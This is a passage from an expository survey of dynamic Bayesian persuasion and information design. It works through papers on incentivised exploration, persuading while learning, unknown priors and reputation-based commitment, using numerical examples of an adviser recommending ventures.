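It also requires private recommendations. If everyone could see them, a recommendation sent to only some receivers would reveal that the platform had no proof. The platform also could not launch a public campaign on a fixed date, because the chance that proof arrives at exactly that moment is negligible, so receivers would know that the campaign was unfounded. The best public policy starts the campaign at a random time and continues it until the belief falls to p*. With the same numbers, the probability that an unfounded campaign has begun is 0.34 after three months and reaches 0.60 only after almost fourteen, and none begins after that.

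### Starting without research

A platform can also get started without any research if the option receivers choose by default has an uncertain payoff. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, consider two options, each with a fixed payoff that nobody knows at first. Receivers arrive one at a time and know their place in the queue, but they don't see the choices or payoffs of those before them. A planner sees all past choices and payoffs and wants to maximize the average payoff.

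In their example, the first option's reward is between −1 and 5 and the second's is between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The average rewards are 2 and 0, so the first receiver picks the first option, and the planner learns its reward.

If he published this payoff, the second receiver would try the other option only if the first had paid less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, everybody would choose the first option forever. If he instead recommends the other option whenever the first paid less than 1, the receiver is willing to follow, because the first option pays 0 on average in those cases, the same as the other option. The other option is then tried one time in three.

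The third receiver may hear "choose the second option" for two reasons. With probability 1/6, the second receiver has tested it and found it better, by 2.53 on average. Otherwise, the third receiver is being asked to test it herself. If the planner asks her to do so when the first option paid between 1 and 2.46, this happens with probability 0.24 and costs her 1.73 on average. Both products of probability and payoff are 0.42, so she is just willing to comply. The planner can continue in this way:

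| Receiver | Tests the second option if the first paid |
|---|---|
| 2 | less than 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 |

(Kremer and colleagues give 3.23 instead of 2.46 and finish with the fourth receiver, but their calculation leaves out the chance that the second receiver's test went badly.)

The best policy always has this form, with rising thresholds. A receiver loses least by testing when the first option has paid little, which is also when later receivers gain most from an early test. If a policy had an early receiver test when the first option's payoff was high and a later one test when it was low, the planner could swap the two, keep the early receiver's expected loss unchanged, and do better overall.

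The number of receivers who might have to test does not depend on the length of the queue. In the example, the total loss from tests after the second receiver's is 2, averaged over the first option's possible payoffs. Each of these testers except the last loses at least 0.42, so there can be at most five of them. All other receivers get the better option. The average loss, compared with a planner who could give orders, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of receivers.

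The planner asks for less testing when the queue is short, because fewer people remain to benefit. With 100 receivers, the planner asks no one to test the second option if the first option's payoff was above about 4.07. The second option would beat a payoff of 4.07 by only 0.043 on average, counting the cases where it does worse as zero. Over the 95 people behind the fifth receiver, that gain adds up to no more than the 4.07 the fifth receiver would give up by testing.

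Receivers are easier to persuade when they know less about their place in the queue, just as Iyer and colleagues' investors were when they knew less about the past. If receivers 2 to 6 can't tell which of the five places they have, the planner can have the second receiver do all the testing, whatever the first option's payoff, because each of the five knows she is four times as likely to benefit from the test as to carry it out. If no one knows her place, each receiver wants what is best for the average receiver, as the planner does.

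If the first option's lowest possible payoff were at least as high as the second's average payoff, no recommendation would persuade anyone to test the second. Each receiver could work out that everyone before her had rightly chosen the first. In that case only money would help. A planner with a small budget should spend all of it on the second receiver and leave the rest of the policy unchanged.

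### Noisy experience

If payoffs vary from one receiver to the next, one visit rarely shows whether a restaurant is good, so the planner has to test each option many times. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The usual measure of success is regret, the total payoff receivers would have gotten from the best single option minus the total they actually got.

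Kremer and colleagues adapt their thresholds to this case by giving the same recommendation to large blocks of receivers. The average loss per receiver then falls roughly like 1/T^(1/3). Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, do better by dropping weak options as soon as the evidence turns against them. With m options, and a gap of Δ between the average payoffs of the best and the second best, their regret is at most

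C + c₀ × min{(m/Δ) log T, √(mT log T)},

where c₀ is a fixed number and C depends only on the receivers' prior beliefs. Per receiver, the loss falls roughly like 1/√T. For a million receivers, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

When no one needs to be persuaded, the best algorithms have a similar bound without C, so receivers' freedom to refuse adds only a fixed amount to the bound. But C can be very large. It is larger the harder it is to convince someone to try an option that looks bad, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable.

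Mansour and colleagues also show how to turn any learning algorithm into one whose recommendations receivers will follow. The original algorithm then advances about one step for every L receivers, where L again depends on the prior. This works even if the algorithm is designed for an unusual goal, such as finding the worst options so that a regulator can ban them. No receiver expects to do worse than she would by ignoring the advice, which they regard as a form of fairness. They suggest medical trials as an application, since paying patients to take part can attract an unrepresentative group.

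### News that comes anyway

In *Persuading while Learning*, the sender receives information about the state whether or not anybody acts. The motivating example is a government that wants people to accept a new vaccine early in a pandemic, while trials are still showing how effective it is. People accept it only if they think it sufficiently likely to be highly effective, but the government wants them vaccinated either way. Like the adviser, it wants adoption for its own sake, whereas the platform wanted receivers to try a doubtful product so that later ones could choose well.

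The sender receives one private signal in each period, so his belief that the quality is high is a martingale, like the receivers' posteriors when the state is fixed. Messages are public, so once a receiver adopts, the sender can stay silent and everyone after her adopts too. His policy is therefore a choice of when to first say "adopt". A receiver who hears it knows only that his belief is one at which he would say it in that period. Her posterior is the average of these beliefs, and it must reach her threshold l for her to adopt.

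Adoption starts earlier if the sender speaks now, but if he waits he will know more and can persuade more often. In the market with three states, the adviser gained by waiting because the state itself had changed. Here the state is fixed and only the sender's knowledge improves.

In a two-period example, the prior is 0.5 and l is 0.72. The first signal is correct with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.8. After the first signal, the sender's belief is 0.75 or 0.25.

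A greedy sender says "adopt" whenever his belief is 0.75 and about 6 percent of the time when it is 0.25, so his average belief when he says "adopt" is 0.72. The first receiver adopts with probability 0.53. If she doesn't, the sender's belief is 0.25, and a favourable second signal would raise it only to 0.57, so no later receiver adopts.

If the sender says nothing in the first period, he has four possible beliefs in the second: 0.92, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.08. He can combine the 0.92 cases with all of the 0.57 cases and most of the 0.43 cases, so that the second receiver adopts with probability 0.64. He can also split his persuasion between the two periods. The table gives his payoff when adoption is worth 1 to him if it starts in the first period and w if it starts in the second.

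| Policy | Adoption starts in period 1 | Adoption starts in period 2 | Payoff, w = 0.6 | Payoff, w = 0.9 | Payoff, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Some now, some later | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The greedy policy is best if w is below 0.69, waiting is best if w is above 0.955, and the mixed policy is best in between. (The paper prints 0.618 for the lower cut-off and 25/58 for the mixed policy's first-period probability, but neither follows from the example's assumptions.)

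The sender may gain by waiting if the second signal is informative but imperfect, but not if it is worthless or perfect. With a perfect signal, he will know in the second period which cases are good, and he can get as many adoptions as the number of good cases divided by 0.72. An adoption in the first period uses up 0.72 good cases on average, so it means exactly one fewer adoption later, and he would rather have it now. With the signal that is correct 80 percent of the time, an adoption now means giving up more than one later, because it mostly uses up cases with a belief of 0.75. Many of these beliefs would have risen to 0.92, and he could then have pooled them with several doubtful cases and still persuaded receivers to adopt.

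### Which beliefs to use

A sender who wants to persuade some receivers now and keep good prospects for later should not use up his highest beliefs first. *Persuading while Learning* proves that, under a condition on the signals, an interval policy is optimal: in each period, he says "adopt" if his belief lies in an interval around l and stays silent otherwise.

Suppose that after the first signal the sender's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and l is 0.75. To persuade with probability 0.2, he says "adopt" at beliefs between 0.65 and 0.85. At a belief of 0.95 he says nothing, even though the receiver would adopt if she knew it, because next period he can pool that belief with lower ones and still persuade. The greedy policy uses the widest possible interval, from 0.5 to 1.

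The interval uses the least information of all the ways to persuade with a given probability today, so it leaves the sender with the most. The condition ensures that this advantage lasts by requiring that a sender who is better informed than another today will also be better informed tomorrow if both receive the same kind of news. This holds if the signals are independent given the state, and also if the sender's belief moves up or down one step at a time through a fixed set of values.

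An interval policy may not be optimal if the quality of the next signal depends on the current belief. Let l be 2/3 and w be 0.75, and let the sender's belief be 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. He will learn the truth tomorrow if his belief is 1/2, and nothing more otherwise. Under the best interval policy, he says "adopt" now at 1/2 and 3/4 and earns 0.857. He earns 0.875 if he instead says "adopt" now at 1/3 and 3/4 and waits at 1/2, because 1/2 is the only belief at which he learns anything by waiting.

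The best width for the interval depends on what the sender expects to learn. In the example with evenly spread beliefs, suppose that w is 0.96 and that he learns the truth in the second period with probability q and nothing otherwise. The greedy policy is then best if q is below about 0.09 or above about 0.84. For q between roughly 0.12 and 0.5, he should say nothing in the first period. For other values of q, he should use a narrower interval than the greedy sender does.

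### When to persuade at once

The clearest result for many periods comes from *Persuading while Learning*, which shows that a sender whose belief moves along a ladder should be greedy if his discount factor is at most 1/D. Here D is the largest factor by which a single step down can increase the distance from his belief to the threshold. If the rungs are evenly spaced and one of them is the threshold, 1/D is 0.5. If each signal is correct with probability x and the threshold is 0.5, 1/D is 2x² − 2x + 1, which is 0.625 when x is 0.75 and 0.82 when x is 0.9.

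On such a ladder, a greedy sender behaves almost the same as an open one. While his belief is well below the threshold, he cannot persuade anyone, so he loses nothing by publishing every result.

In an example with a single venture, a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the adviser's belief moves up or down by 0.1 each period with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. He publishes everything until his belief reaches 0.5, then stays silent. His belief reaches 0.5 before 0 with probability 0.6, so investors eventually invest with the same probability as if he had known the truth from the start. His only loss is from the delay, which reduces his payoff from the informed adviser's 0.6 to 0.37 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 0.57 at 0.99.

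As in the one-shot problem, half of the ventures people invest in are bad. People keep investing because the adviser no longer shares what it learns. A platform that cared about its receivers would keep publishing results and withdraw its recommendation if the results were bad.

Nobody knows whether the greedy policy is also best for more patient senders who start with no information and whose beliefs move along a ladder. The policy can fail if the sender already knows something at the start, the steps are small and the discount factor is above about 0.71. For example, his first belief might be either 1 or two steps below the threshold. A greedy sender immediately pools the cases where his belief is 1 with some of the others, so that the average belief reaches the threshold. If he waits one period, half of the others will have moved up to one step below the threshold, and he can pool about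 twice as many of them with the same cases where his belief is 1.

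## A sender who does not know the odds

In the models so far, the sender and the receivers agreed on the prior, and the sender usually knew what the receivers wanted. Here, the adviser may see whether each venture is good before he speaks, but not know how often ventures are good. Or he may know the odds, but not what his investors want or what they have read elsewhere. In either case, he can only find out by dealing with one investor after another.

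Most studies of this problem assume that a new state is drawn every period from the same prior. A sender who knew everything would then repeat the one-shot rule. Regret is the total payoff he would expect from doing so for T periods, minus what he actually gets. (In the previous section, regret measured the receivers' losses.) If ventures are good with probability 0.3, an informed adviser expects 0.6T. An adviser who always tells the truth gets 0.3T, so his regret is 0.3T. Under a good learning policy, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per period shrinks to zero.

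### A margin for error

The adviser loses far more by overestimating the prior than by underestimating it. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and investors know this. If the adviser thinks it is 0.31, he recommends 45 percent of bad ventures instead of 43 percent, the posterior after "invest" falls to 0.49, and nobody invests. If he thinks it is 0.29, he recommends 41 percent, and investors invest with probability 0.586 instead of 0.6.

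The sender should plan for the lowest prior he considers plausible. If that is 0.25, he can recommend one bad venture in three, because 25 good ventures in 100 make up for 25 of the 75 bad ones. Since the true prior is 0.3, investors invest with probability 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 0.533. Their posterior after "invest" is 0.56, above the 0.5 they need to invest. In general, planning for a prior m below the true 0.3 lowers the probability of investment by m/(0.7 + m) in each period.

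Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*. In each period, the sender does the following.

1. He estimates the prior by the share of past periods in which each state occurred.
2. He takes all priors within a certain distance of the estimate as plausible. The distance shrinks as his record grows.
3. Among the rules that receivers would obey under every plausible prior, he picks the one that would earn him the most if his estimate were exactly right.
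4. He sees the state, makes the recommendation and adds the state to his record.

Step 3 is a linear programme because receivers who obey a rule at the corners of the plausible set also obey it everywhere inside the set. At the start every prior is plausible, so the sender tells the truth, which receivers will follow whatever the odds.

The table shows the algorithm applied to the adviser over a million periods, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the ventures so far were good. The distance is large enough that the true prior has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever falling outside the plausible set.

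| Ventures seen | Plausible priors | Share of bad ventures he recommends | Probability that an investor invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.69 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 21% | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 35% | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.288 to 0.312 | 40% | 0.58 |

Over the whole million periods, his caution costs him about 33,000 of the 600,000 investments that an informed adviser could expect.

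### Why the square root

Zu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(T log T). The loss in each period is at most proportional to the width of the plausible set, provided that no state is too rare and each action is clearly best for the receiver at some beliefs. That width is proportional to 1/√t after t periods, because the error of an estimated frequency shrinks at that rate. Summing 1/√t over T periods gives at most 2√T. The logarithm comes from requiring the true prior to stay in the plausible set in all T periods.

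The adviser can't do much better. After 10,000 ventures, the share of good ones typically differs from the true prior by about 0.005, so he cannot reliably tell a prior of 0.3 from one of 0.295. If he wants investors to follow his advice in both cases, he must keep a margin of 0.005 when the prior is 0.3. He then loses 0.007 investments per period, or about 70 in all. With a million ventures the margin can be a tenth as large, but he must keep it for a hundred times as many periods, so he loses about 700.

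Zu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √T with a harder example, in which the sender likes only two of the receiver's five actions and each of the two is best for the receiver only in a narrow range of beliefs. The bound holds even if the sender may occasionally recommend an action that receivers should reject.

In Zu and colleagues' model, the receivers don't know the prior either. An investor therefore can't check whether following the advice is worthwhile, and the model assumes she follows it. Zu and colleagues still require recommendations that an informed receiver would obey, because users may later judge how good the advice was and the platform has a reputation to protect. The sender learns nothing from the receivers' choices because they know no more about the odds than he does.

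### Asking receivers who know the odds

If receivers know the prior, their choices reveal it much faster than counting does. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) gives the example of a dating platform that has just entered Boston. The platform doesn't know how often a woman it suggests to a local man is a good match for him, but he may know this from experience. Receivers are short-lived, and the platform knows their payoffs.

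The adviser can learn the prior by watching whether investors follow his recommendations. If he recommends all good ventures and a third of the bad ones, an investor follows a recommendation only if the prior is at least 0.25. If he recommends 60 percent of the bad ones instead, she follows it only if the prior is at least 0.375. When the prior is 0.3, she accepts the first recommendation and refuses the second, so he knows that the prior lies between 0.25 and 0.375. He can then test the midpoint and keep halving the interval. Ten responses narrow the prior down to an interval shorter than 0.001. He would need to see about 210,000 ventures to estimate it that accurately by counting the good ones. He doesn't need to see whether the ventures are good if someone else, such as a testing laboratory, produces the recommendations.

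With T periods to go, the sender needs about log₂ T answers, or 20 for a million periods, to narrow the interval to length 1/T. After that, he loses only about one more investment in total by leaving a small margin. The regret is therefore of order log T, and Li and Lin prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order in general.

With only two actions, as in the adviser's case, they reduce the regret to order log log T, the best possible order. The improvement comes from testing priors from the cautious side. Suppose the adviser knows the prior to within 0.01. He can start at the bottom of that range and test higher priors in steps of 0.0001. Each accepted test loses him very little, since he is only slightly too cautious, and all of them together lose him about one investment. The first refusal loses him about one more and leaves a range of 0.0001, which he can search in steps of 0.00000001.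 Each stage loses him about the same amount and squares the width of the range, so a million periods require only a few stages.

An investor who stays might not answer honestly. She could refuse a recommendation she would otherwise accept, so that the adviser thinks she is more pessimistic than she really is and gives her better advice from then on. *Learning to Design Information* studies such a receiver. Its main example is a language-model provider that charges a business by the token and wants the business to go ahead with every request. The provider knows the true odds that a request will succeed but has to learn the business's own belief about them, which may be wrong.

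The algorithm discourages lying by responding slowly. After each question, the sender records the receiver's answer, then keeps the same rule for a fixed number of periods and ignores what she does during that wait. If each period gives her at most 1 and her discount factor is 0.9, a wait of 87 periods reduces the possible gain from a lie to less than 0.001. She then lies only when she is almost indifferent, which barely distorts the estimate. The sender still asks on the order of log T questions, but he now waits on the order of log T periods after each, so his regret is of order log² T. If the receiver doesn't discount the future, no algorithm can keep the regret below order T.

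The same order holds against a tougher comparison, a sender who knows the receiver's belief and also threatens silence. The usual margin makes today's recommendation more convincing but may make the advice as a whole less valuable to the receiver, which weakens the threat. The algorithm therefore uses a margin that never lowers the receiver's expected payoff from following the advice.

### Receivers whose payoffs are unknown

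*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) considers a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receivers' payoffs, while the receivers know both. The sender sees each state and each receiver's choice.

Suppose an investor gains G from a good venture and loses L from a bad one. If the adviser recommends all good ventures and a share y of the bad ones, she follows him as long as y is at most pG/((1 − p)L). Her choices can reveal this ratio, but not the prior p or the payoffs separately. The ratio is 3/7 in the running example, but it would be the same if the prior were 0.6 and L were 3.5 times G. Bacchiocchi and colleagues have the sender learn such combinations directly. If he estimated the prior and the payoffs separately, even a tiny error could make him overlook an action he could have persuaded her to take.

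The adviser needs to know only the ratio, because all investments earn him the same fee. A sender who must weigh several actions also needs to know the prior, which he can now learn only by counting states. The regret is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better.

Receivers may also differ from one another. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020), everyone knows the prior, and the sender knows which types of receiver exist and what each type wants, but not which type he will face next. The sequence of types can be anything, even one that an adversary chose in advance to hurt him, so his results are compared with those of the best single rule in hindsight.

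Suppose that bold investors invest once their belief reaches 0.5, and cautious ones only once it reaches 0.8. The adviser has to consider only three rules, each of which moves the belief either to 0 or to a target of 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Aiming for 0.5 persuades a bold investor with probability 0.6 and never persuades a cautious one. Aiming for 0.8 persuades either type with probability 0.375, and telling the truth does so with probability 0.3. In hindsight, he should have aimed for 0.5 if more than 62.5 percent of the investors were bold, and for 0.8 otherwise.

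If the sender learns each investor's type after she acts, he can work out what every rule would have earned and use the better ones more often. Castiglioni and colleagues show that his regret is then of order √T. But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of states, and so does the computation in each period. They prove that no fast algorithm can achieve low regret on every such problem, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

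If the adviser sees only the investor's choice, he learns less. An investor who stays out at a belief of 0 or invests at 0.8 could be of either type, and only her choice at 0.5 reveals her type. Castiglioni and colleagues had a bound of order T^(4/5) for this case. In *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023) lowered it to the best possible order, √T up to logarithmic factors. They also found that the computation becomes fast if receivers report their types.

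### Receivers with unknown sources

The adviser may know the odds and the investors' payoffs but not what else they read. Suppose every investor reads a review that is correct with probability 0.8, like the private signals of Lorecchio's clients. The best one-shot rule again moves an investor's belief to 0.2 or 0.8, and earns the adviser 0.433 at a prior of 0.3. But he can't find this rule without knowing how reliable the review is. The old rule, which moves her belief to 0 or 0.5, earns him only 0.3, because at 0.5 she invests only if the review is favourable. That is less than the 0.38 he would earn by saying nothing.

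*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how a sender can learn the odds when the receiver has two actions. He creates different beliefs and records how often she acts in each state at each belief. In the example, an investor never invests at a belief below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8 she invests in 80 percent of good ventures and 20 percent of bad ones, and from 0.8 on she always invests. The adviser learns from the positions of the two jumps in her investment rate at which beliefs a favourable or an unfavourable review changes her decision. He learns from the sizes of the jumps how often she gets each kind of review in each state.

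With many states, her sources can divide the possible beliefs into too many regions to explore one by one. Vurankaya and Topcu instead explore a single line from beliefs at which she would normally refuse to beliefs at which she would normally accept. Along this line, the frequency with which she accepts can only rise, and it jumps at most once for each review she might have read, so the sender can locate the jumps by repeatedly halving intervals. He ignores reviews that are very rare or almost conclusive, because they are hard to detect and matter little.

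The number of exploratory periods grows only polynomially with the number of states and possible reviews. To compute the final rule, however, the sender must work out which action the receiver will take for every combination of his message and her review, which takes exponential time. Regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring these factors and constants, that is about 32,000 over a million periods, compared with 1,000 if regret were of order √T.

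Vurankaya and Topcu contrast their result with one by Bollini and colleagues, also from 2026, about related games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower of unknown type responds. In those games, a leader who sees only the follower's actions generally cannot keep regret below order T. The sender in the persuasion problem has an advantage because he also sees the state, which is correlated with what the receiver has read.

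### When receivers' actions change the market

*Sequential Information Design*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, adds learning to a model like the earlier one with quiet and busy markets. The same stretch of H periods repeats T times. The sender knows what the receivers want, but at first he doesn't know the odds, his own payoffs or how actions change the market. The receivers are short-lived and follow his advice only if it is good for them under the true odds.

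The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of payoffs and pessimistic estimates of the odds. If the adviser has rarely persuaded anyone in a busy market, he assumes that the fees there are as high as his data allow, so he tries persuading investors there and learns what the fees are. But when he decides how many bad ventures to recommend, he keeps a margin like that of Zu and colleagues, because if he overestimated the odds, investors would refuse and the market wouldn't move as he intended.

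Wu and colleagues prove that the regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the two principles could have conflicted because pessimism limits what the sender can try. Their bound is proportional to H², so doubling the length of each stretch quadruples it.

### When no sender can always be right

In the problems above, a sender who knew nothing about the odds could always fall back on telling the truth. Another 2022 paper with the same main title, *Sequential Information Design* by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, shows that this can fail when the receiver makes a series of decisions with chance events between them. The receiver is far-sighted within each series, and neither side knows the odds. The sender sees the chance events as they happen and recommends an action at each step.

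Suppose an investor has to choose between two funds. One succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε and the other with probability 0.5 − ε, but the adviser doesn't know which is which. The outcomes aren't determined until after the investor chooses, so the only useful advice is which fund has the better odds. With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.0006, the adviser can't reliably work this out even from the complete record.

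If an algorithm almost certainly never recommends the second fund when the first is better, it would probably also never recommend the second fund when the second is better, and would therefore recommend the worse fund in every round. So no algorithm can, with high probability, give the receiver the right recommendation in every round. But the harm in this example is small, because an investor who always chose the worse fund would lose only about 12 successes in 10,000 rounds.

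Bernasconi and colleagues therefore limit the receiver's total loss instead of ruling out every bad recommendation. They assume that she follows the advice, and they measure her regret as well as the sender's. If the sender sees the outcome of every chance event, including those that the receiver's choices made irrelevant, both regrets are of order √T.

If the sender sees only the events that the receiver actually encounters, he has to steer her through every branch to learn the odds, which creates a trade-off between his regret and hers. He can keep his regret at order √T by exploring for about √T rounds, but hers is then of order T^(3/4). If he explores for about T^(2/3) rounds, both regrets are of order T^(2/3). Between these two points, no algorithm can lower the order of one regret without raising the order of the other. If he explores for more than about T^(2/3) rounds, the exploratory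 rounds themselves cause most of her loss.

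## Can a long-lived sender do without commitment?

In every model so far, the sender is assumed to keep to the rule he announced, even when he has to learn the odds. The usual defence of this assumption is that a sender who meets many receivers has a reputation to lose. If investors catch the adviser praising a bad venture, later investors may ignore him, and that risk may keep him to his rule even though nothing binds him.

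Best and Quigley (2017) examine this argument in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, with a sender who never commits to anything. Suppose a new venture comes up each period and is good with probability 0.3. The adviser sees its quality and says whatever he likes. After the investor acts, everyone learns whether the venture was good, which economists call perfect monitoring. Later investors know all past messages and outcomes.

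Reputation can make this adviser honest. Suppose investors follow his advice until he recommends a bad venture, then ignore him forever. If he is honest, he earns 0.3 per period on average. A lie earns him one fee today and costs him 0.3 in every later period, a loss worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) today. He therefore stays honest if δ is at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The threat is credible because an ignored adviser has no reason to say anything useful, so investors are right to ignore him.

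### Why lying gains him nothing

With commitment, the sender could earn 0.6 by recommending three in seven bad ventures. Without it, nobody can make him follow the lottery, so he will do so only if recommending a bad venture and rejecting it are worth the same to him. Recommending it earns him a fee of 1 today, so it must cost him exactly 1 in later fees. He recommends a bad venture in 0.7 × 3/7 = 30 percent of all periods. His fees average 0.6 and the later losses average 0.3, which leaves him with 0.3, the same as if he always told the truth.

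If the adviser is very patient, investors have to ignore him for about 3.3 periods after each lie to cancel his gain from it. Between these punishments, they trust him for 3.3 periods on average and he earns two fees, so he again averages 0.3 fees per period over the full 6.7 periods. The investors do worse than with an honest adviser, because the one-shot rule gains them nothing even while they trust him.

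*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, proves that no cleverer punishment helps. In any equilibrium, the adviser must sometimes say "don't invest" about a bad venture, or send another message that keeps the investor out, because investors' posteriors average 0.3 and cannot all be 0.5 or more. He is indifferent among the messages he might send about a bad venture, so he would earn the same if he happened to send this one every time. He would then earn fees only on good ventures, which are 30 percent of the total, so no equilibrium can be worth more than 0.3 to him.

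In general, for each rule the sender could use, Best and Quigley take the lowest payoff among the messages he sends in each state and average these payoffs over the states. The highest average across rules is the most he can earn without commitment, and a sufficiently patient sender can earn it. In the running example, this is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. In their own example, where the prior is 1/3, the sender can earn 1/3 without commitment and 2/3 with it.

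### Rules without a lottery

The limit equals the commitment payoff if the best rule sends only one message in each state. Such a rule is a partition of the states, since it sorts them into groups and gives each group its own message. Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the commitment payoff if and only if monitoring is perfect and the best commitment rule is a partition. (They set aside coincidences in which two different messages earn the sender the same.)

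The loss from lacking commitment can be much smaller than in the running example. In the earlier example with good, weak and terrible markets, a committed adviser earns 0.75. If the state is new every period, a patient adviser without commitment can still recommend all good and weak markets and earn 0.7. He loses only the 0.05 that a committed adviser earns by recommending one in six terrible markets at random. If quality varied continuously, the best rule would recommend every market above some cutoff, and a patient adviser would lose nothing.

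A partition need not reveal the state fully. Best and Quigley cite a model of monetary policy by Tamura in which the central bank does best by grouping several states together in its announcements, without randomizing. The bank can therefore rely on its reputation if the public later finds out what it knew. As an example of such later disclosure, Best and Quigley point to the minutes that the Federal Reserve and other central banks now publish within a month of their meetings.

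When the best rule does need a lottery, the sender can let others check the outcome afterwards. Best and Quigley suggest that he toss a coin in a cup and look at it before he speaks, and that the receiver lift the cup after she has acted. For a prior of 0.3, he needs a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a coin. The adviser recommends a bad venture only if the number is below 3/7. The investor doesn't know the number when she decides, so her posterior after "invest" is 0.5, as under commitment. Afterwards everyone can check that he kept to the rule. Recommending a bad venture when the number is higher would end his credibility, so a patient adviser never does it, and he earns the full 0.6. Online, cryptographic methods can replace the cup.

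The adviser can also do without the coin if he faces many investors at once. Suppose 70 investors ask about the same venture, and he privately says "invest" to all of them if it is good and to 30 chosen at random if it is bad. An investor who hears "invest" then has a posterior of 0.5 that the venture is good, and anyone can later check the adviser's honesty by counting how many invested.

### Reviews that are sometimes wrong

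So far, everyone learned the truth after each period. Now suppose that a customer's review is correct only with probability p. A lie then leads to a bad review with probability p, so each bad review has to cost the adviser 1/p for the expected punishment to equal his fee. But honest recommendations also lead to bad reviews, with probability 1 − p. The most he can earn falls to

0.3 × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = 0.3 × (2p − 1)/p.

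The adviser earns 0.27 when reviews are right 90 percent of the time and 0.1 when they are right 60 percent of the time. Investors also lose, because they spend part of the time ignoring an honest adviser.

Investors cannot solve this problem by looking at many reviews together, even though errors average out. An investor who knows the whole history trusts the adviser only if lying to her in the current period would hurt him enough. If a test over many periods leaves him room to lie, he will do so at moments that investors can predict, and they will ignore him then.

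Best and Quigley therefore propose a "review aggregator", an intermediary such as an online marketplace that collects the reviews and publishes only a rating, good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long phase, and then the aggregator tests the adviser's record. If he passes, another good phase begins. If he fails, his rating is bad for a fixed number of periods, and everyone ignores him. Investors see the current rating but not the reviews, and they don't know how much of the phase has passed.

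Suppose a good phase covers 10,000 ventures, reviews are accurate, and the adviser passes if at most 2,950 of the ventures he recommended were bad. He will use the whole allowance as early as he can, since he prefers early fees to late ones. He recommends every venture for about the first 4,200 periods and tells the truth for the remaining 5,800. An investor who knew she was among the first 4,200 would ignore him, but she knows only that his rating is good. Over the whole phase, he recommends about 3,000 good ventures and 2,950 bad ones, so her posterior that a recommended venture is good is just above 0.5, and she invests. He earns about 0.595 per period.

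The adviser could gain about 4,050 extra fees by recommending everything throughout the good phase. To outweigh that gain, the bad phase must last at least 6,800 periods, and he must be patient enough to care about them. With imperfect reviews, the test also needs a margin for errors, but a longer phase allows a proportionally smaller margin.

| What later investors can see | Adviser's payoff, accurate reviews | Adviser's payoff, reviews right 90% of the time |
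|---|---|---|
| All messages and reviews | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Also the random number he used | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Only a summary rating | Close to 0.60 | Close to 0.60 |

The published article, *Persuasion for the Long Run* by Best and Quigley (2024), generalizes the result. With a record of coarse summary statistics, a sender can sustain, with no loss of payoff, any communication equilibrium he prefers to one-shot talk.

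The scheme still needs the aggregator to commit. Best and Quigley consider this a weaker requirement than the original, because the aggregator knows nothing about the current venture and only has to process the record in a fixed way. It can also publish the full record after each phase to prove that it did so. Their results assume a new state every period, and they leave open how an aggregator should work when states are correlated over time.

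Investors don't always benefit from ratings. If reviews are right only 60 percent of the time, a rating that enforces honesty raises both sides' payoffs from 0.1 to nearly 0.3. If reviews are accurate, investors can already earn 0.3 from an honest adviser, and a rating that lets the adviser earn almost 0.6 leaves them with almost nothing. A marketplace that takes a share of sellers' profits will choose a rating between these two, and it will choose a stricter one if dissatisfied customers leave more readily.

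Best and Quigley also apply the idea to American stockbrokers, whose industry body required them in 2002 to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. By the following year, "buy" recommendations had fallen from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and prices reacted more strongly to them. This fits a model in which a published total limits how often a broker can say "buy". But the model doesn't show that clients gained. Unlike the aggregator's test, the brokers' totals also don't reflect how the recommended stocks performed.

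### A chance that the sender is committed

In these models, investors are certain that the adviser will say whatever is in his interest. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, instead allow a chance, perhaps tiny, that he is a committed type who recommends all good ventures and a fixed share of bad ones, say 20 percent. The adviser's reputation is the probability investors assign to his being this type. Monitoring is perfect, and investors see the full record.

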